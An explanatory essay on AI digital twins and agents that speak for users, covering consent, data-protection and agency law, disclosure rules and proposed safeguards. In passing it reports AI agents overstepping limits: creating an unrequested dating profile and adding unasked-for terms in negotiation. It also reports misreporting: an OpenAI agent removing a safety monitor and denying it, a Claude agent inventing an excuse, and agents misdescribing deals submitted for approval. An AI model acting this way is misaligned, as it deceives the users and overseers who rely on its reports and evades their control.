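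Staff at a gaming media firm in Shandong province have worked with a digital twin of a colleague who resigned, according to China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*. The model was trained, with his agreement, on his working habits and conversations. It can answer routine questions, organize spreadsheets, prepare slides and send calendar invitations.

An anonymous source at the firm said that the twin was not as smart as the real person. It may still be useful for tasks such as making spreadsheets, which need to be correct but don't need to resemble his work. Questions he used to settle by judgement, such as which client could wait, would be a harder test. According to The Straits Times, the start-up Sensay plans to make twins of departing employees that companies can keep consulting. Such questions would be central to that use.

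### A twin at the job interview

Job seekers can create twins of themselves on TwinCafe, which Ashutosh Garg, the head of the recruitment software company Eightfold AI, launched in 2026. A candidate uploads a résumé, a LinkedIn profile and work samples, and gets a link to share with recruiters. Stoller (2026) reports in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* that Garg hopes recruiters will question the twin first and save the real interview for matters that need a person. He also imagines recruiters sending their own agents, so that a company could interview every applicant.

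Garg says the twin can "fill in the blanks", for example about a career break, and would spare recruiters some of the fact-checking. But a twin built from a résumé can't verify the claims in it and can repeat false ones. If the documents don't explain a gap between two jobs, the twin has to guess or decline to answer. A wrong guess could lose the candidate the job, or get her an interview because of something she never said. She would have no reason to suspect this unless she could read the conversation.

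### The dating profile that Jack Luo did not ask for

*Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes how Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, unintentionally ended up with a kind of digital twin. He had installed OpenClaw, a tool that lets an AI agent carry out tasks for its user, and told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, "and other platforms". The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates.

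The profile described him as someone who would "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights". Luo said that it didn't really show who he was. He was looking for love, but he had never asked the agent to help. With more information about Luo, the agent might have written a better profile, but it still wouldn't have had his permission to publish one. His instruction was broad, though, and the agent arguably stayed within it.

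Luo had no matches when AFP spoke to him, so the mistake seems to have done little harm. He also knew about it, which is unusual for this kind of error, since a user can only report an unwanted profile after discovering it. AFP found a worse case on the site, a popular profile that used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and had never agreed to appear there. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation in Hong Kong, thought someone had probably linked an agent to a fake account with her pictures. Agents on the site could keep matching and exchanging messages on Chong's behalf while she didn't know she had a profile.

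## Whose consent a digital twin needs

Jack Luo's agent had at least vague permission to act for him, while June Chong had given nobody permission. Most people who end up in a digital twin are somewhere in between. Nora might agree to have one without foreseeing what it will be used for. Daniel's words are in her messages, though nobody asked for his consent. If an employer wants the twin, the employee may agree only because refusing seems risky.

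### What Nora agrees to

Suppose the company behind Nora's agent shows her one button, "Create my twin". Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, would replace it with separate permissions for collecting data, modelling the person, simulating her reactions, intervening in her life, acting in her name, sharing with others and any later use. The aim is to prevent "consent laundering", where agreement to one of these passes for agreement to the rest. Nora's own choices might look like this:

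| Permission | What she allows | What she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Her work chat | Messages to her sister |
| Building the twin | A model of how she answers invitations | A model of her moods or politics |
| Using it | Drafting replies | Accepting invitations, or helping her manager to assess her |
| Audience | Colleagues she knows | Clients and recruiters |

The audience should have its own row because a twin's manner depends on who the user was talking to in the messages it draws on. When Wellyanto and colleagues gave an early prototype only the lead author's WhatsApp messages, which were mostly with family, it was polite and reserved. A prototype that drew only on his Tinder messages was "aggressively flirty". He might accept each imitation in its own setting but not want the flirty one to write to his family.

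These choices also affect accuracy. If Nora withholds the messages to her sister, the twin can't learn from them that she has given up evening events. She is entitled to accept a less accurate twin in exchange for privacy, but the company should tell her that she is doing so.

Her consent should also be informed, but nobody can tell her in advance which questions her twin will get wrong. Even Su and colleagues' blind audit of their interviews was little help in identifying which predictions would fail.

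The company could give her an error rate instead. Suppose it tests the twin on 50 of her old invitations and the twin gets 45 right. The measured error rate is 10 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 22 percent. If the twin answers 200 invitations a year, it would get about 7 to 44 of them wrong, and she wouldn't know which ones.

People do consent to risks that nobody can list. Patients in a drug trial accept unknown side effects on the understanding that someone will monitor them and they can leave. Nora could reasonably accept a twin on similar terms if she knows the likely range of error rates and which kinds of questions twins answer badly, and if the company limits the damage a wrong answer can do. The twin would need to be tested again if its base model changed.

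### The people on the other side of the messages

People who build a digital twin from their own messages can't consent for the people they corresponded with. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used contained conversations with 2,949 people who had not explicitly consented, including friends who had since died. The researchers apply the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. A friend who confides in someone by private message has not agreed to let a system search that message for material.

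As a precaution, only the lead author read other people's messages. He removed sensitive conversations by hand, replaced names with codes and deleted the key before the messages left his computer. A facilitator could stop any chat in which the imitation revealed someone's private details, but this never happened. At the end, the team destroyed the archive and the search index.

These steps reduced the risk to the 2,949 people but did not give them a say. They also mean that an imitation can recall less, because it lacks names, and that nobody can now repeat the experiment.

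Commercial products have made the problem more common. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Sataua (2026) points out in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that one person can give access to years of conversations without permission from anyone else in them. Because the plugin reads a copy on the user's own computer, the messaging service has no chance to ask the others for consent. Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging platforms to notify the other person, respect a refusal for a particular conversation and let people withdraw access later.

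Requiring everyone's agreement would rule out most archives. Even if each of the 2,949 people had a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would is

0.999^2,949 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. A refusal that removes only one conversation is more workable, but the platform still has to decide how to treat people who never reply. If silence means no, old archives lose most of their contents. If it means yes, they include people who have changed their number and never saw the question. Wellyanto and colleagues leave this open. A developer could avoid part of the problem by keeping only Nora's side, which is enough to learn her style, though "count me in" means little without the invitation.

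Research on public posts also raises the question of consent. The ethics statement of *TwinVoice* relies on the licences of its public datasets and mentions informed consent only for the annotators. A licence to reuse a post is weak evidence that its writer would agree to have a model predict her next reply.

### When the employer wants the twin

Employees write many of their messages on company systems, so an employer may be able to build a twin without asking them for anything. In *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, the legal scholar Yang Chen (2026) argues that employees seem to have many legal protections but have little control in practice, which Chen calls a "rights mirage". Copyright and trade secret law often favour the employer. The right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their identity, rarely covers an ordinary person's way of working. Contract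 law can treat a signature as consent even when the employee had little choice.

British employees may be able to refuse a digital twin. According to Mondaq's *AI digital twins in the workplace*, refusing to take part is unlikely to be a fundamental breach of contract unless the contract clearly requires cooperation, and an employer who tries to force employees to take part risks claims of constructive dismissal. But employees can refuse only if they know about the twin, and the same article warns that employers may reuse information from everyday work in ways that staff did not reasonably expect.

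A free choice would also mean that employees who refuse keep the same job and prospects, which is hard to guarantee once twins influence careers. MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* describes how a company might simulate an employee's performance under pressure before deciding on a promotion. Twins have been poor at predicting how people resolve dilemmas, so the employee could lose the promotion because of a wrong prediction. A colleague who refused to be simulated might seem to have something to hide.

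The man in Shandong whose company copied him had agreed to it, but the law firm Gowling WLG says it is unclear whether former employees could object that continued use of their twin exploits their professional persona. It advises employers to settle ownership and later use of the twin in the employment contract. People usually sign these contracts before they have written any messages at the company, so they can hardly know what they are giving away.

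Chen proposes notice, meaningful consent or collective bargaining, limits on use, and payment, rather than a ban on these twins. Employers have a selfish reason to accept these protections, because Chen expects employees who fear being copied to share less of what they know, which would leave their twins with worse records to work from.

### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and Britain has its own version. The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes. An instruction to join "other platforms" would probably not be specific enough. European regulators have also long doubted that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data.

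Consent is one of the legal grounds on which a company can use personal data. Another is "legitimate interest", which the company has to weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health, religious beliefs and political opinions, and explicit consent is one of a limited number of grounds for using it. Ten years of private messages will contain plenty of such data about Nora and her friends.

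The law can also cover things that Nora never disclosed. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, and in *Nowak* (2017) the EU's Court of Justice held that this included an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script. By the same reasoning, a twin's prediction that Nora would decline an invitation is probably her personal data. The court added that the comments were also information about the examiner. This suggests that Daniel's message describing Nora may be information about both of them.

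Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. How this applies to a guess is less obvious. In *Nowak*, the court judged accuracy by the purpose of the data, so a wrong exam answer can be an accurate record of what the candidate knew. A private log that reads "70 percent likely to accept" may likewise be accurate even if Nora declines. But if the agent sends that guess to Daniel as "Nora accepts", the message is false. Correcting the underlying model is harder than correcting a log. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that people have trouble using their rights of access and correction when the information about them exists only as a model's internal numbers.

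The GDPR does not apply to someone's purely personal or household activities, so it may not restrict Nora if she runs a twin for her private correspondence. Wellyanto and colleagues stress that this exemption only puts her outside the law's scope and does not give her Daniel's permission. The exemption also doesn't cover the company that provides the twin.

The rules may soon loosen. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission wants to let companies rely on legitimate interest to train or operate AI systems, under certain conditions. The Commission also proposed that data with names replaced by codes should not count as personal for an organization that can't trace the codes back to people. That could have exempted an archive like Wellyanto and colleagues' from the law once it reached an AI provider.

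The EU's national governments agreed their position on the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data but make AI training easier. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that this creates "massive loopholes". A European Trade Union Institute study, described in Netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. The governments' position is a starting point for negotiations, and the existing GDPR still applies.

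### A British bill about personality, and American laws about faces

In Britain, the MP Chi Onwurah introduced a bill that deals directly with digital twins, the *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), on September 9, 2026. It is a ten-minute-rule bill, a type that lets MPs outside the government propose a law in a short speech. Few such bills pass, and Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, considers this one unlikely to pass without government support.

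The bill would ban creating a digital twin of a person without their explicit consent, which children under 13 could not give. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, Onwurah provisionally defines a digital twin as an electronic representation of an individual made to simulate "human appearance and/or cognitive performance". The characteristics listed in the definition include speech, knowledge, personality, values and preferences. The definition would therefore cover a text-only agent that imitates Nora's opinions.

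The planned exemptions are vaguer. They may include "educational research purposes", which could mean any research at a university or only research about education. Twins of the dead might also be exempt, although the dead can't object to their twins or correct them.

American laws on digital replicas mostly protect how someone looks and sounds. According to MPA, California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, requires clear consent before an employer can use AI replicas of a worker's voice or visual likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness. IAPP's *Mirror mirror navigating privacy and AI compliance with digital clones* notes that Illinois requires consent to collect biometric information such as voiceprints or facial geometry. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, also defined a digital replica by voice and visual likeness.

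An American company could thus need Nora's permission to clone her voice for a ten-second greeting, but not, under these laws, to build a twin that predicts her views on abortion without using her voice. Tennessee's protection of names might help her if a company sold the twin as "Ask Nora", but it would not if an insurer used the twin privately.

### Withdrawal, deletion and opinions that change

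Under the GDPR, Nora can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't undo what was lawful before, so if her agent has already accepted Daniel's invitation, she still has to write to him herself. How completely the company can delete the twin depends on how it was built:

- **A persona in the prompt, or retrieval.** The company can delete the records, along with the search index and any summaries or logs made from them. It can also remove only Daniel's messages.
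- **Fine-tuning with a separate set of weights for Nora.** The company can delete the whole set. To remove only Daniel's messages, it has to train a new set without them.
- **Fine-tuning one model on many people.** No separate part of the model belongs to Nora, so the most reliable remedy is to retrain it without her data. Faster methods of making a model forget exist, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

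A developer who takes withdrawal seriously therefore has a reason to prefer retrieval, even though the volunteer's friends in the Individual Turing Test found the fine-tuned twins more convincing. Separate weights are a reasonable compromise. None of these methods can recall a copy that somebody else has made, such as a package of instructions based on a former colleague. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest letting people demand the removal of unauthorized clones through a procedure modelled on copyright takedown notices. This could work for a clone on a public website, but not for one stored on a stranger's computer.

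Even if Nora is content with her twin, it may also become outdated. If the company built it in February, it won't reflect her decision in March to give up evening events. Wellyanto and colleagues call the growing gap between an imitation and its owner "identity drift". They propose occasionally asking a friend whether a message came from the person or the AI, and refreshing the data when the friend can tell. This would catch outdated slang, but a friend who hasn't heard that Nora changed her mind would find the twin's old answer convincing. Refreshing the data also brings in new messages from other people, who have even less reason to expect their messages to be used this way.

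Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish the power to pause or deactivate a twin from a stronger requirement to retire it when it is outdated or unsafe. One way to meet that requirement would be to let permission expire after, say, six months unless Nora answers a few new questions, compares her answers with the twin's and renews her permission.

### How strict the rules should be

The best argument for requiring permission is that people can't object to a twin they don't know about. Bonagiri and colleagues call these "shadow twins" and warn that companies already have much of the data needed to make them. Wellyanto and colleagues' imitation needed no special hardware and no training, so a malicious individual could build a similar one. Existing law doesn't reliably protect people. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that Britain's rules on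 AI are "patchy and confused" and leave some people who are harmed without redress.

Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* argues that a person should have ultimate rights over the use, transfer and deletion of their twin, even if a corporation made it. Bonagiri and colleagues reject the idea of ownership and prefer specific rights, such as correction and objection. Their approach better suits twins built from message archives, because if Nora owned her twin, she would also own a system built partly from what Daniel told her in confidence.

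The main danger of a strict permission rule is that it could cover too much. *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill* (Onwurah, 2026) describes a definition meant to cover any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. The bill's long title also mentions modelling a person's behaviour. If Nora's assistant learns that she likes aisle seats, it can easily ask her permission. If it learns that Daniel is always ten minutes late and adjusts her calendar, it is modelling his behaviour, and a literal reading of the bill might require his explicit consent.

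The effect on research would depend on where the data came from. The Stanford and Columbia teams worked with paid participants, whom they could ask for consent, but researchers who study old public posts often can't reach the writers. Shared tools such as *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) could also have problems if people had consented to one study but not to later simulations. Some of the people who would benefit most from a twin, such as those with advanced dementia who need help with memory, may be unable to consent. Bonagiri and colleagues list such cases as an open question.

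It would be better to base the requirement for explicit permission on how the model is used. Guessing when Daniel will arrive does him little harm, but speaking as him, or helping an employer or insurer judge him, can harm him a great deal, so the builder should have to ask him first. Research that does neither could go ahead under independent review, with strict limits on publishing anything about a particular person.

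### Better twins reveal more

Higher individual fidelity will make Nora's twin misrepresent her less often, but it will also expose more of her. A twin that always gives the most common answer reveals nothing about her, but one that predicts her answers perfectly could answer questions that she would refuse to answer herself. A recruiter who would hesitate to ask Nora whether she wants children could ask her twin, and she might never find out.

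Bonagiri and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient, Diego, whose clinic simulates his reactions before changing his treatment. An accurate twin could help his therapist avoid a message that would make him ashamed. It could also help a company find the message that would best exploit him, or an insurer predict that he will stop taking his medication. Accuracy makes all these uses more effective, so we cannot infer from Diego's permission for the first that he would permit the others.

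Judging by the Columbia and Stanford results, today's twins may be best at revealing political opinions, which the law treats as sensitive, and worst at making the decisions Nora wants to delegate.

Better fidelity doesn't help the other parties much either. A twin that remembers Nora's conversations more accurately can repeat more of what Daniel told her, and an employee whose twin is very accurate gives his employer a reason to do without him. A company that makes Nora's twin substantially more accurate should ask for her permission again, because she agreed to a twin that could guess less about her.

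## Who answers for what an agent says in its user's name

Even if Nora has agreed to everything her agent does, the agent can still tell Daniel something untrue about her. Misrepresentation here means attributing to the user a belief or preference they don't hold, or a promise they didn't make. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for a false statement that leads someone into a contract. "Nora thinks panels are a waste of time" misrepresents a belief if she enjoys them, and "Nora never works on Fridays" misrepresents a preference if she only prefers to work on other days.

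Promises are different from opinions, because an agent can misrepresent a promise without being wrong about the user. If Nora's agent accepts Daniel's invitation and she would have accepted too, it has predicted her correctly, but she still didn't promise anything. She may have to keep that promise anyway, whereas her agent telling Daniel that she dislikes panels doesn't make her dislike them.

### A bicycle sold for $240

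The law of agency determines when one person's words bind another. Suppose Nora asks Omar to sell her bicycle and tells him to accept no less than $300. She tells a buyer that Omar is handling the sale, and Omar accepts $240.

An agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes his principal wants, based on the principal's words or conduct. Omar had no actual authority to accept $240, because Nora had told him not to. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own words or conduct lead the other party to reasonably believe that he may act for the principal. Nora sent the buyer to Omar and never mentioned a limit, so the sale binds her. She can claim her loss from Omar, which is $60 if somebody else would have paid $300. If the buyer had known about the limit, or if Omar had accepted $5, the buyer could not reasonably have believed that Nora agreed, and Nora could keep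 the bicycle.

Suppose Nora's AI agent makes the sale instead of Omar. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of agency law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, also lets programs form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The buyer can therefore probably hold Nora to the price, but she can't recover the $60 from the program as she could from Omar.

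Nora could try to recover her loss from the company that made the agent, though terms of service usually limit such claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so it would not cover a loss from a bad price.

Clear limits like Nora's $300 are also the easy case. Suppose she had only said "get a fair price", and the agent accepted $240 because similar bicycles sell for that. She would have refused, because the bicycle was her mother's. A human assistant who made this mistake would have had actual authority, because he reasonably believed she would accept the price. Many of twins' mistakes are of this kind. The law of agency gives Nora much less protection when an agent follows her instructions but misjudges her wishes than when it ignores her instructions.

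Agents also make offers about things that nobody asked them to negotiate. In one negotiation run by Pan and colleagues, an engineer's agent offered to lower the hourly rate to $100 in return for guaranteed follow-on work, which was not one of the terms under negotiation.

If the agent writes as Nora, the buyer sees an acceptance from her account and doesn't know there is an agent, so he has no reason to question its authority. Courts generally judge an acceptance by how it would look to a reasonable person, so impersonation probably makes it harder for Nora to get out of the sale.

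### Two rulings about software that made mistakes

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had told him, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal described this as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and rejected the argument. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it hard for Nora to blame her agent.

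Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a much larger mistake in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the deals, but the majority held that it had no right to. A party can sometimes escape a contract if the other side knew about its mistake. Because a program can't know anything, the judges asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the software. That test is harder to apply to a language model than to a program that follows fixed rules, because the model's developer can't foresee what it will agree to on Nora's behalf.

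Both cases involved businesses and their own software. A private person whose agent misjudged her may get more sympathy, but the other party is as innocent as Air Canada's customer was, and Nora chose to use the agent.

Scholars mostly agree that people and companies should answer for AI agents, but they emphasize different problems. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that the law should hold AI programs to objective standards of behaviour, because it makes little sense to ask what a program intended. The people and companies who deploy the programs would be responsible for meeting those standards. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt writes that principals usually control human agents by paying them well, watching them and punishing disloyalty. He doubts these methods will work on systems whose decisions are hard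 to interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

### When recipients must be told about the AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design those systems so that people are informed they are dealing with an AI. They must be informed by the time the interaction begins, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

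Whether the rule protects Daniel depends on who sends the message. If the agent drafts a reply and Nora sends it, the system has interacted with Nora, who knows what it is. If the agent replies on its own, there is a strong argument that it is interacting directly with Daniel and that the provider must make sure he knows it is an AI. On this reading, a company can't lawfully sell an agent in the EU that secretly converses as its user. The duty falls on the company, though, so Nora doesn't break this rule by using such an agent.

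Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Such a mark helps Daniel only if his email program detects it and tells him. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose it, unless the use is purely personal. A European bank whose chief executive sent a clone to speak to analysts, as Sam Sidhu did, would have to say so at the start rather than half an hour later. The deepfake rule would not cover an email written in his style, because the Act's definition of a deepfake includes only images, audio and video.

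American rules are narrower. Since 2019, California has banned bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. Neither law seems to cover an agent that invites someone to a panel in its user's name.

All these rules are about who or what wrote a message. They don't require anyone to tell Daniel whether Nora has seen the answer or agrees with it, which he needs to know before he prints the programme.

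### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers publish their own rules for how their models should behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its rulebook, the Model Spec, around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a guide for situations that a model's instructions don't cover. One new passage, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), comes close to prohibiting misrepresentation. Under it, OpenAI's model, GPT, may point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made".

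OpenAI wrote this about models that might overrule a user for her own good, but it applies just as well to an agent that accepts Daniel's invitation because Nora usually says yes. The agent could still accept routine invitations if Nora had told it to, since she would then have made that decision herself.

The new Spec also has a section on how a model should use memories and past conversations to understand what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that the model should not read too much into this material or reveal private information from it. An agent that declines Daniel's invitation should therefore not quote Nora's message to her sister as the reason.

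OpenAI's previous *Model Spec* (2025) was more specific about acting for a user. It told the model to agree with the user on what it may do, which costs are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. It listed sending emails among the side effects the model should minimize, and prohibited deception unless the instructions explicitly authorized it. If a user described a conflict with a colleague, the model could offer advice but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

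The revision lets users override the principle on side effects, which they could not do before. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it made no practical difference. Under either version, Nora can probably tell her agent to send messages freely.

Under one default in the 2025 version, the model should generally assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. This suits an ordinary assistant choosing a spreadsheet's format, but not a digital twin. An agent that answered invitations this way would reply for every user as most people would, which is the majority baseline.

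Anthropic's rules focus more on the person on the other side. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to help the people it works with or on behalf of, and to avoid deceiving anyone. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent their interests. It must also never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely wants to know. Claude can therefore write in Nora's style, but it can't keep up the impersonation if Daniel asks, "Is this really you?"

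The constitution is strict about honesty partly because of Claude's influence. Anthropic argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, that as AIs become more capable, people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them. This standard applies to Claude's own sincere statements, and a letter that Nora asked for and will sign is her statement. If Claude decides to write "Count me in!" and sends it without showing her, it is less clear whose statement that is.

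*Avoiding harm*, a chapter of the constitution, generally holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does on its own judgement than for things a user explicitly requested. If Nora says "tell Daniel yes", she has made the decision, but if Claude works out from her old messages that she would say yes, the decision is largely Claude's, even though the message has her name on it.

Both companies have rules for how their models should behave, but the models don't always follow them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. In Anthropic's market experiment, a Claude agent made up a house move to explain a late reply.

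The rules also don't specify who pays for such mistakes. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) hold people accountable for using its services inappropriately, and don't replace anyone's legal or professional duties. Nora did nothing inappropriate when she let her agent answer Daniel, so she can rely only on ordinary law and whatever the terms of service allow.

### Assistants and lawyers guess too

The main argument for letting agents speak for people is that human representatives have always had to guess. An assistant who has worked for Nora for a year accepts some invitations without asking, and is sometimes wrong. Nora tolerates this because checking every reply would take as long as writing it. She isn't consistent either. Participants in the Stanford study repeated only 79.5 percent of their survey answers two weeks later, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from an agent. Human representatives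 also misbehave, and Pan and colleagues cite research suggesting that how involved the people they represent are affects both how they bargain and how often they act improperly.

This is a good argument for delegating routine matters, but the comparison with lawyers supports caution about the rest. The American Bar Association's model rules let lawyers choose the tactics but reserve the most important commitments for the client, including whether to settle a case and, in a criminal case, how to plead. A lawyer who is sure that her client would accept a settlement offer still has to ask her.

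The main reply to the argument is that a twin's mistakes, unlike an assistant's, lean towards the average answer, are stated in the first person, and may go unnoticed.

Suppose 70 percent of employees always accept evening invitations and 30 percent always decline. If every agent accepts, 70 percent of the replies are right, but the agents are wrong every time for the other 30 percent, so all the harm falls on people with unusual preferences. Su and colleagues warn that predictions like those in their dilemma study would systematically misrepresent people who differ from the majority. An assistant may share this tendency at first, but after one complaint from Nora he is likely to remember that she isn't like most people.

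A human assistant also writes under his own name. If he writes "I think Nora is free on Thursday, but let me check," Daniel knows that the answer is a guess and whom to ask about it. Daniel knows neither of these things if an agent writes "Thursday's perfect!" from Nora's account. Because the message sounds like her and is what most people would say, he also has no reason to mention it to her.

The first of these differences may shrink as twins improve. A developer could remove the other two today by having the agent write as Nora's assistant and tell her what it has said.

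### What each safeguard can and cannot do

Researchers and developers have suggested many ways of limiting the damage. Six of them address different failures, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the message as AI | The recipient thinks the user wrote it | Tested for how readers react, not for whether it prevents harm |
| Stating uncertainty | A guess looks like a firm answer | Researchers have scored agents' probabilities; using them in messages is a proposal |
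| Citing the user's own words | Nobody can check what the answer rests on | Tested indirectly, with discouraging results |
| Asking before value-laden choices | The agent substitutes a common answer for the user's | The need is well supported; consultation tested with simulated users |
| Approval before commitments | The agent makes a promise that the user did not | Tested with simulated users |
| A right to retract | The user discovers the mistake too late | Only proposed |

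Labelling the agent's messages lets Daniel know that Nora may not have written the reply, but it doesn't make the reply more accurate. It also has a drawback, since employees in the Wade test rated answers as less helpful when they believed an AI had written them. A label that states the agent's limits would be more useful. If every message says "I can suggest times, but only Nora can accept", Daniel can't reasonably believe that the agent is allowed to accept for her. This would weaken any claim based on apparent authority, and Daniel would know to wait for Nora to accept before printing her name.

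**Stating uncertainty** is useful mainly if it changes what the agent does. A simple rule is that the agent should act without asking only if

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake < cost of asking

where p is the probability that it is right. If a wrong acceptance costs Nora an hour of apologies and rearranging, and answering a question takes her a minute, the agent needs to be more than 98.3 percent sure. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time and receives 200 invitations a year. Asking about all of them would cost her 200 minutes, while never asking would lead to about 20 mistakes and cost her 1,200. This leaves out Daniel's time, which makes the case for asking stronger. But the rule works only if the agent is right about how often it is right, and the twins in Fell's energy study were more decisive than their users.

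**Citing the user's own words** can be a misleading check on an agent's honesty, as Su and colleagues' results show. They had the model support each prediction with up to two exact quotations from the interview. Predictions that quoted an answer to a follow-up question were right 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 39.7 percent for those that quoted only answers to the core questions. The difference could be due to chance. The majority baseline was also about seven points more accurate on the first group, so the model had probably quoted follow-up answers on easier questions. Longer interviews contained more relevant evidence, but the people who gave them were no easier to predict.

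A real quotation can therefore make a wrong guess look well founded. Nora did write "count me in" to a dozen organizers, but those messages are out of date. Quotations are still useful if the agent shows them to Nora, who can see that they no longer apply. Daniel can't tell, and he shouldn't be reading her private messages anyway.

**Asking before value-laden choices** follows from Su and colleagues' advice not to delegate them "without checking back". Their study shows why an agent should ask but did not test whether asking works. Pan and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing this, because its simulated users could advise the agent before and during the negotiation. Their advice raised payouts by 36 percent in a game about the price of a single item and by 26 percent when the parties split $100, but by only 12 percent in the sale of a bicycle and 1 percent in the sale of a used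 car. It made no clear difference in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods that each side valued differently. Advice seems to have helped the agents demand more, but not find trades that suited both sides.

The experiment probably understates the value of asking in Nora's case, because the agents without a user had a full statement of the user's preferences in their prompts, while Nora's agent has to guess hers. Recognizing which choices involve her values is a harder problem. An evening panel looks like a scheduling question unless the agent knows about her father. Nora could reduce this risk by listing the kinds of request that always need her answer, such as anything in the evening.

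**Approval before commitments** sends every commitment to the user, so the agent does not have to recognize which choices are difficult. It is the most direct protection against promises she did not make. But some agents in Pan and colleagues' study misdescribed the deal they submitted for approval, so Nora should see the exact message Daniel will receive, not just a summary. The 2025 Model Spec also warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them used to approving everything. Nobody in Pan and colleagues' study could become bored or careless as a person does, so experiments with real users need to measure how often people catch a wrong reply after approving 50 good ones.

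**A right to retract** would cover the mistakes that other safeguards miss. The law provides this right only in part. European consumers can usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days. That would help if Nora's agent bought the wrong bicycle from a shop, but not if she wanted to get back the one she sold to a private buyer.

The parties can create such a right themselves by making the agent's acceptance provisional. The agent might write, "Nora's assistant has reserved Thursday evening for the panel. This becomes final if she confirms by noon tomorrow." Daniel then knows that the booking isn't final, and he can offer the place to somebody else if she doesn't confirm. Requiring confirmation protects Nora, because if silence counted as agreement, she would have to notice the mistake in time. The 2025 Model Spec supports part of this approach, since it instructs the model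 to favour actions that are easy to reverse and to document what it has done. Without such a record, Nora might first learn about the panel when she sees her name on the programme.
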